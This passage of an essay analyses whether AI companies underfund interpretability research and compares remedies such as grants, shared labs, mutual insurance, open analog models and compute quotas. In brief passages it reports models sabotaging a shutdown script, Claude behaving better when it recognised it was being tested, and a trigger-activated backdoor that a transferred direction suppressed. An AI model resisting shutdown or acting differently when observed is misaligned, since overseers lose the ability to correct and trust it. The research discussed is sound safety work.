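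Anthropic is limited by computing power rather than money. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, but Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so compute used for research can't serve them. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Moving $1 million of compute from customers to interpretability could therefore cost it up to $6.8 million in sales, if customers would have bought the extra service at the same price. Much of this would also be a loss to society, because customers would go without a service worth at least as much to them as they would have paid. Scarce compute therefore lowers both the amount of research that is best for society and the amount a developer chooses.

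Safety can also cost a company money that doesn't appear in its research budget. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. The delay probably cost the company money, but it didn't teach anyone how the model works.

Anthropic also has some legal freedom to spend more on research than profit alone would justify. It is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose doesn't commit it to any particular amount of research.

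### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike, was given four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Part of the plan was to automate the search for problems inside models.

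Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. In June, OpenAI still published an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, which came largely from members of the team.

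The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which made it smaller than it sounded. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. At that rate, an amount equal to 20 percent of one year's spending would be about 7 percent of spending a year later, 2 percent after two years and less than 1 percent after three. So OpenAI could have kept its promise and still been devoting only a tiny share of its compute to the problem by the end of the four years.

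The episode is good evidence that a developer's announced plan can differ a lot from its spending. It is weaker evidence of what developers do now, since most of the people and nearly all the models have changed.

### Staff and outside funding

According to Axios, every frontier developer now has a team working on what its own AI is doing. In April 2024 Anthropic put its interpretability team at about 17 people, out of an estimated 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. The field has grown since, but it was that small even after ChatGPT's success had made AI a very large business.

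A team's headcount and compute use can change independently, because some methods need much more compute than others. Building a linear probe may take very little, while training a suite of autoencoders for a large model takes a lot.

Governments and philanthropists also pay for research on AI safety. Some of the larger programmes were:

- The US National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy announced $20 million in 2023 for research on safe machine learning systems.
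- Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, planned in early 2025 to spend about $40 million over five months on technical AI safety research, including interpretability.
- The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, with companies and other governments among its partners.

Each of these is much smaller than the roughly $360 million for Anthropic's safety compute over six months. The comparison isn't quite fair, because grants mostly pay for people and the Anthropic figure leaves out salaries. Outside funders can probably fill some gaps in research on general findings and methods, but not in research on closed models such as Claude and GPT.

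### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by people at five companies and six American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as being about safety and reliability, of which 795 had academic authors and 383 had corporate ones.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit by author. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. The table shows all generative AI papers counted this way, not only those about safety.

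| | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google) | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 19 |
| Stanford | 828 | 24 |
| MIT | 607 | 20 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 30 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 23 |
| New York University | 411 | 17 |

The companies published less than half as many papers as the universities, but other researchers cited the companies' papers much more. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

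The citation figures can depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. The researchers also did not collect papers from Meta's website, so Meta's count is probably too low.

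About 16 percent of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. The companies' figure depends on what they choose to publish, so it may overstate how much of their research is about safety. Suppose a company writes 100 papers, 10 of them about safety. If it publishes all 10 but holds back half of the others for commercial reasons, safety makes up 18 percent of its published papers but only 10 percent of its research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, which may have been protecting its lead or moving researchers onto its Gemini models.

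By topic, the companies' influence came mostly from alignment and from testing models, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks. Overall there were about 2.3 academic papers for every corporate one, but the ratio varied a lot:

| Topic | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Academic papers per corporate paper |
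|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Influence on users, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy, such as made-up facts | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

The companies came closest to the universities on accuracy, which their customers notice immediately, and were furthest behind on misinformation, where much of the harm falls on other people. This fits Trout's distinction between accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt outsiders. The numbers are small and a keyword search is crude, so the evidence is only mild support for it.

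Strauss and colleagues think too little research is done on what happens when people use AI systems in the real world, and they blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from the models themselves. They point out that Anthropic was announcing work on the inner workings of its models while it was also documenting people using Claude for fraud and malware, and they saw no comparable investment in research on safeguards for models already in use. They would therefore not necessarily want companies to spend more on interpretability. If they are right, a developer could be doing too little safety research overall and still put too much of it into interpretability.

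The number of safety papers a company has also depends on what counts as safety. Oscar Delaney and colleagues found only 80 papers on technical safety from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, but they used a narrower definition, covered fewer companies and looked at a shorter period. Neither count measures basic understanding. Both may include papers that explain nothing about how a model works, such as one on making a chatbot less rude, and leave out papers that do, such as one on how models do arithmetic.

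The Strauss count also stops in March 2025, before Anthropic released its circuit-tracing code and before most of the other tools described in the previous section. It gives a small note the same weight as a five-year project.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Even with an exact budget for interpretability, we couldn't tell how much of it paid for basic research, because the kind of work has been changing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave several reasons for turning away from fully reverse-engineering models.

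One was that its main tool, the sparse autoencoder, had done badly in a practical test. Earlier that year, the team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Simple linear probes worked almost perfectly. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did worse, although the autoencoders took far more work to make. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

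Another reason was that models had started to do things worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. The team also thought very powerful AI might arrive soon, which would leave little time for a programme that might need decades.

DeepMind researchers recommended starting from a problem that matters, choosing a measurable task to stand in for it, and trying the simplest method first. One of their examples came from experiments by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, in which some models sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down. This looked like a drive for self-preservation. The DeepMind researchers read a model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its neurons, and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that the shutdown came before its task, it stopped interfering.

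Looking inside a model does sometimes help. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers found directions in the model's activity that were related to recognising tests, and suppressed them. The model then behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests, so its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising that it was being tested. The DeepMind team cited this as the kind of work it wanted more of. In September 2026, Axios quoted Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who leads work on stress-testing alignment, as saying that auditing models was getting hard and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

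Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of the ambitious programme soon after the DeepMind post. He argued that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful explanations of what models do, and cited OpenAI's sparse models as an example. So at least one developer was still funding this kind of research when another had turned away from it.

### What Anthropic continued

Anthropic also continued ambitious work for a while. Its July 2026 paper on verbalizable representations, which introduced the Jacobian lens, addresses a very general question. A verbalizable representation is something in a model's internal activity that the model could put into words, even if it doesn't. The paper compares these representations to a "global workspace", which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain consciousness. In his theory, many specialised mental processes work separately,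 and a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them.

No product depends on whether language models have a global workspace, but the lens also lets Anthropic see steps in a model's reasoning that the model doesn't write down, such as "spider" in the question about legs. Lindsey cited the growing amount of unwritten reasoning as a reason the interpretability team changed its priorities, so the paper also helped with the team's practical goals. The work seems to fall in Pasteur's Quadrant, Donald Stokes's term for research that seeks deep understanding to solve practical problems.

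The paper makes it harder to sort interpretability work into basic research that companies neglect and applied research that they fund. Anthropic paid for a single project that produced a general finding any developer could learn from, a method that works on other models, and facts about Claude. When the team later moved towards work with quicker results, it kept some basic science, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

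### Underprovision or good judgement

Nelson and Arrow would have predicted the move towards practical work. A developer captures more of the value of a detector it can use next month than of a general theory its rivals can read. But sensible researchers would also make this move if the ambitious programme wasn't working.

These are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a programme to reverse-engineer models costs $30 million. If it succeeds, it is worth $1 billion in total, of which the developer gets $100 million.

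| Chance of success | Average value to everyone | Average value to the developer | Worth funding for society? | Does the developer fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $400 million | $40 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | $100 million | $10 million | Yes | No |
| 2% | $20 million | $2 million | No | No |

If the developer drops the programme, we learn only that it thinks the chance of success is below 30 percent. Dropping it is a mistake for society only if the chance is above 3 percent. To judge the decision, we need to know how much the disappointing results should lower our estimate of the chance.

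The results count quite strongly against sparse autoencoders as the main route to understanding models. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method, and different teams got different maps of the same model. The results count less against the wider goal, because a theory could be correct without being the best way to build a practical tool such as a detector of harmful requests. Cammarata claims that most of the neurons he sampled have one main meaning. If that holds up, researchers may have given up on some of the older methods too soon.

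The DeepMind team also recommended the pragmatic approach to academics, who have no product to sell. If commercial pressure alone explained the team's position, we would expect the team to want universities to do the slow work that companies can't justify. The recommendation suggests that the team's members sincerely changed their minds about what works, although people who work at a company may come to share its sense of urgency.

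Urgency is the weakest argument that the shift is good judgement. If powerful AI is coming within a few years, research that takes twenty years is a poor investment, but the developers themselves are largely setting that schedule. A team can be right to choose quick projects given the race, while society would be better off with a slower race and longer projects.

Nelson's work on developing rival aircraft designs suggests that a field can become too narrow even if each team makes the right choice. If every interpretability team moves to whatever looks most useful this year, nobody will find out whether the harder approach would have worked. Abandoning autoencoders as the main line of work looks like a good decision on the evidence so far, but it would be worrying if no well-funded group kept trying to explain models fully.

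### The missing measurement

Low spending wouldn't show underinvestment even if we knew the exact amount. To know whether the roughly $360 million Anthropic spends on safety compute is too little, we need to know what the next million would achieve. With the square-root curve from earlier, and amounts in millions, $360 million is the best amount if A, the productivity of research, is about 19. If A is twice as large, the best amount is four times higher, and if A is half as large, Anthropic is spending four times the best amount. Nobody has estimated A for safety research as a whole, and interpretability is only part of that research.

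Models of the AI race can't establish the right budget for safety research either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between customers, safety research and making its models more capable. A regulator minimizes the risk of catastrophe, subject to a limit on how much service customers lose. In the main calculation, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. If the starting chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan assumed both starting points, and the regulator's limit on lost service also affects how much safety research the developer does. A starting chance of 1 percent, or a different limit, would lead to a different budget.

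The study of NIH grants suggests a way to start measuring this. A funder that scores interpretability proposals could compare the projects just above its cutoff with those just below, and check a few years later which findings other researchers had used and which had helped catch faults in released models. This would require many proposals, and it would still miss the research that only a developer can do on its own closed model.

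## Ways to close a funding gap

Proposals to increase research into how AI models work address different causes of a shortfall, so a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|
| Grants | A developer doesn't count what its findings are worth to others |
| A shared laboratory | Each developer's findings help its rivals |
| Compulsory insurance through a jointly owned insurer | Findings help rivals, and accidents harm outsiders |
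| A small open model released beside each flagship | Outsiders can't look inside closed models |
| A required share of computing power for safety research | Research that delays the next model sends customers to rivals |

### Grants

A grant pays for benefits that no company would collect, and works best for general findings and methods.

In 2026 the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences ran a pilot programme for interpretability. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project over one to three years, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026). A broader Schmidt Sciences programme on trustworthy AI offered up to $5 million per project. A $1 million grant over three years pays for perhaps two or three researchers and a modest amount of computing.

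Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes a pilot that sought ways to detect deception by language models, ways to make models more truthful, and applications of both. Developers already have business reasons to work on these problems. A grant adds most when it pays for work that developers would not otherwise do, so a funder with no product to sell could put more of its money into general questions.

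The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, published a memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, that asks the US government to fund more of this work and make interpretability a strategic priority in its national AI research plan. The plan's priorities are meant for risky research that companies are unlikely to fund because it may not pay off soon, which is close to Nelson's argument. The memo suggests grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one to its specification.

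An advance market commitment would suit a tool whose performance people can measure, such as one that finds 95 percent of the flaws that testers have hidden in a set of models. It wouldn't suit a general finding, because nobody can specify an unknown discovery in advance.

FAS doesn't say how much any of this should cost. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an interpretability programme led by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but didn't set a budget either.

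In response to the government's request for comments on that plan, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that outsiders need access to models as well as money. They noted that people studying reasoning models were concentrating on China's DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had released reasoning models earlier but didn't let outsiders see inside them.

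They asked for computing power set aside for interpretability, a federal working group on standards, and steady funding for the National Deep Inference Fabric. This system runs a researcher's code alongside a model on secure computers, so the researcher can record and change the model's internal activity without downloading its weights. The National Science Foundation gave $9 million to start it in 2024. David Bau directs the project, and Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, so both would benefit from more funding for interpretability.

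Access like this would let outsiders check facts about a closed model, which a grant alone wouldn't allow. But the developer has to agree and may worry that recordings of a model's activity would reveal trade secrets. Bau and colleagues propose monitoring what researchers do and limiting how much they can download.

Grants may also not buy much extra research quickly. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee argued that a large part of US government spending on R&D had gone into higher pay for scientists and engineers, because their numbers grow slowly. Few people have experience in interpretability, and AI companies can outbid universities for them. A big new programme might therefore raise salaries more than it increased research, at least until it had trained more people.

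### Shared laboratories

Nelson's idea of a laboratory funded by a whole industry addresses spillovers between rivals. Like the five developers who shared the cost of a project, the laboratory's members consider a finding's value to each other but not to the public.

In 1987, 14 American chip makers and the US government set up Sematech, a research consortium with a budget of about $200 million a year, half of it public. In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that its members together spent about $300 million a year less on R&D than they otherwise would have. Sematech therefore failed if its goal was to raise spending, but Irwin and Klenow thought the members were sharing results and no longer needed to repeat each other's work, which would make the same research cheaper.

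Sematech worked mainly on manufacturing methods and equipment, and its members kept their chip designs to themselves. AI developers could similarly share methods for studying models without sharing the models.

The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is an industry association, not a laboratory. With philanthropic donors, it set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, at first mainly for better ways to test models. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their systems. Both steps are useful, but neither is a joint programme to find out how models work. The $10 million is also less than 3 percent of the rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety computing over half a year.

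Developers sometimes pool money with other funders. In 2026 Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm joined Schmidt Sciences, a British government research agency and a foundation to offer grants of up to $1 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. A developer would have trouble solving this problem alone because the agents may come from several companies.

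Competition law makes a shared laboratory harder to set up, because companies that meet to discuss research could also agree on prices or release dates. Since 1984, US law has reduced the damages registered research ventures can face in antitrust cases, but it doesn't exempt them. Members also have a reason to keep their best researchers and ideas for themselves.

### A jointly owned insurer

Trout has proposed a way to combine shared research with a reason for developers to care about harm to outsiders. The law would require each of the few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against catastrophic accidents. They could not get this cover from a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, as many large companies do for other risks.

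Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell cover much above $500 million. The developers would then have a strong reason to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as American nuclear power companies did. An accident at one member would cost all the others money, so they would have a reason to fund research that made everyone safer and to share the results. Trout describes this as in effect forcing companies into a joint venture on safety research.

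Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $200 million a year, though a mutual would return any surplus to its members. Only part of the premiums would pay for research.

Insurance can also make people less careful, as Arrow pointed out. In studies of pollution insurance, companies insured against small, frequent spills sometimes took less care, while insurance against disasters such as leaking waste tanks seems to have improved safety. This supports Trout's choice to cover only catastrophes.

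A mutual would be a weaker source of money for basic research. Trout accepts that it wouldn't fund speculative new ways of building AI that were unrelated to its members' current products. He says research on controlling untrustworthy AI and on testing for dangerous abilities would probably benefit, and that mechanistic interpretability might.

The insurer could even have a reason to avoid some research. If courts judge a developer by its industry's normal practice, members can keep claims low by keeping that standard low. A study showing that much better precautions were possible would expose them all to lawsuits. Trout therefore prefers a rule that makes developers pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless.

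Pricing the insurance is also hard because nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Trout replies that insurers can still refuse cover to companies that skip basic precautions, and that a government agency would have the same trouble judging the risk.

### Small open models

Upadhyay and colleagues, all at the AI company Martian, want to require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to release a small open "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many weights as the frontier model. The developer would train it on the same data, then use distillation to make it imitate the frontier model.

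Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759 to make and host. This looks far too low. The estimate assumes that training takes 5,700 hours on one graphics processor, whereas Meta reported using about 1.3 million hours for its Llama 3 model of the same size. At their price of about $12.29 an hour, that much computing would cost $16 million, but a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing could easily afford it.

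Their evidence that findings transfer comes mostly from experiments with directions like the refusal direction described earlier. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to misbehave whenever it saw a trigger, and found a direction that stopped it. When they transferred the direction to two larger models with the same flaw, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100 percent to less than 5 percent.

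But the "larger" models had only 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, and Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models may behave in ways that small ones don't. For instance, a small analog might never detect that it was being tested, which would make it useless for studying how the larger model detects tests. Distillation also trains the analog to give the same answers as the larger model, but the analog could compute them differently.

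The proposal could hurt developers more than its supporters expect. Researchers trained a 32-billion-weight model on the output of DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion weights, and it came fairly close to R1 on a mathematics test. At just under 5 percent of R1's size, it would have been within the proposal's limit. A free model that good would take customers from the company that had to release it. To prevent this, Upadhyay and colleagues would limit the analog's abilities, but researchers would learn less about the flagship from a weaker analog. They also report that Meta lost no business from its open models, but Meta earns its money from advertising, so its experience is weak evidence about a company that sells access to its models.

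Proponents of releasing analogs base their economic case on Arrow, and say that releasing them would overcome the underinvestment he described. But it would more directly address the other problem he described, underuse. Analogs would make research cheaper for universities and nonprofits, but they would still need grants, and a developer that expects free help from them may do less research itself.

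### A required share of computing power

If every developer has to set aside computing power for safety research, none of them loses customers to rivals by doing so. The developers still have to choose which other uses of computing power to cut. In the main calculation of Gan's model, a developer starts with 45 percent of its computing power going to customers, 50 percent to capability research, which makes models stronger, and 5 percent to safety research.

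At these shares, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts, at which point Gan assumes the danger of losing control of it ends. A regulator who wants more safety research during that time can shift computing power to it from customers or from capability research.

Taking resources for safety research from customers gives them less service but doesn't delay stronger models. Taking those resources from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives, but people also live with each dangerous model for longer, and customers wait longer for better ones.

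Whether customers lose less by giving up computing power or by waiting longer for capability research to finish depends on how much of that research's computing power they can use when it ends. If they can use all of it, they gain a lot when the 18 months are over, so a delay hurts them a lot and they should give up computing power instead. If its owners built it for training and can't use it to serve customers, a delay does little harm, and capability research should give up some computing power too. In the main calculation, the computing power should come from customers if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all computing power at the end.

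The table shows the best fixed shares when the regulator caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the value of their service over the 18 months.

| | Customers can use all the freed computing power | Customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Safety research | 14.8% | 14.3% |
| Customers | 35.2% | 45.0% |
| Delay | None | 1.2 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 57.7% | 54.8% |

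The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent without the extra safety research. Doing most of the safety work early lowers it to 51 percent, because early knowledge reduces the risk for longer. In the first column, customers lose about 22 percent of their computing power but only 11.5 percent of the value, because Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of computing power.

Where the computing power for extra safety research should come from depends on how developers use theirs now. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent, it should give some up, regardless of what customers could use later. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes that developers should slow capability work to make room for extra safety research. Gan accepts that the other 73 percent includes free users and internal use,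 so the research share may be below 64 percent.

The assumed 75 percent chance comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts. In the same example, the group judges that stricter safety rules would cut the chance to 40 percent. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to work out how productive safety research is.

The starting risk doesn't change where the computing power should come from, but it greatly affects whether the policy is worthwhile. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 5 percent, the best rule that takes computing power only from customers cuts it to about 2.6 percent. The same loss of service cuts a 75 percent chance to 51 percent. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, capability research should keep all its computing power, even when customers couldn't use what it would give up.

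Gan's model has only one developer. It represents rivals by a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late, so it can't show how requiring a share of computing power for safety research would affect the race. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes monitoring and independent audits but, as Gan notes, sets no computing power aside for safety research.

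### Telling understanding from capability research

Several of these remedies require someone to decide which research qualifies. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on understanding its models and $300 million on making them more capable, and the government refunds half of what it spends on understanding. If the developer relabels a tenth of its capability research as research on understanding, its refund rises from $5 million to $20 million without any additional research being done.

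Even honest developers would have trouble applying the labels. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate for safety work relied on best-effort labels. Some work also belongs in both categories, such as the research on induction heads that helped people design a faster kind of model.

Gan tested how much this matters by having the regulator choose fixed shares before learning how safety research works. If safety research did not speed up capability, not knowing how productive it was raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points over an informed choice. If it did speed up capability, the regulator's ignorance could raise that chance by 5.9 points if customers could use all the freed computing power.

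Tax credits and required shares are much easier to abuse than grants or a requirement to release analogs. A regulator can check whether a developer has released an analog without classifying any research, and a grant reviewer can read the proposal and later the published results. The government could limit a tax credit to work that the developer publishes, which would let outsiders check how the research was labeled and encourage sharing, but the credit would then exclude findings that are too dangerous to publish.

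Government purchasing that favors interpretable models has a similar weakness. FAS accepts that it is currently difficult to rank companies by their interpretability work. An agency that ranked them by paper count or team size would reward effort that might explain nothing.

Even perfect labels for safety research wouldn't guarantee more understanding, because a developer could meet a required share entirely with filters and tests.

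### What a doubter would do instead

Someone who thinks developers already have enough reason to study their models would start with the harm to outsiders. Clear rules about who pays for accidents let a developer choose the cheapest way to prevent them, whether a filter, a better test or a theory of how the model works, so the government doesn't have to know which is best. But the rules work badly for a disaster that would bankrupt the company.

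A skeptic would rely on customer demand to address ordinary faults. Even Trout, who wants compulsory insurance for catastrophes, thinks intervention is harder to justify for small and medium product failures, because businesses already want protection against them and insurers have begun to sell it. Government agencies could also buy AI systems based on tested reliability, without asking how the developer achieved it.

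Doubters could also support changes that cost the public very little, such as clearer permission for rivals to share a laboratory or a ban on contracts that stop former employees from criticising a company. Prizes might appeal to them too, since an unclaimed prize costs little.

Demsetz would want any new programme, with its administrative costs and mistakes, compared with what would happen without it. Schmidt Sciences' reviewers already judge proposals against set criteria, so with enough applicants the funder could compare projects just above and just below its cutoff, as suggested earlier. If the rejected teams found other money and did equally useful work, that would be a good reason to oppose a larger programme.
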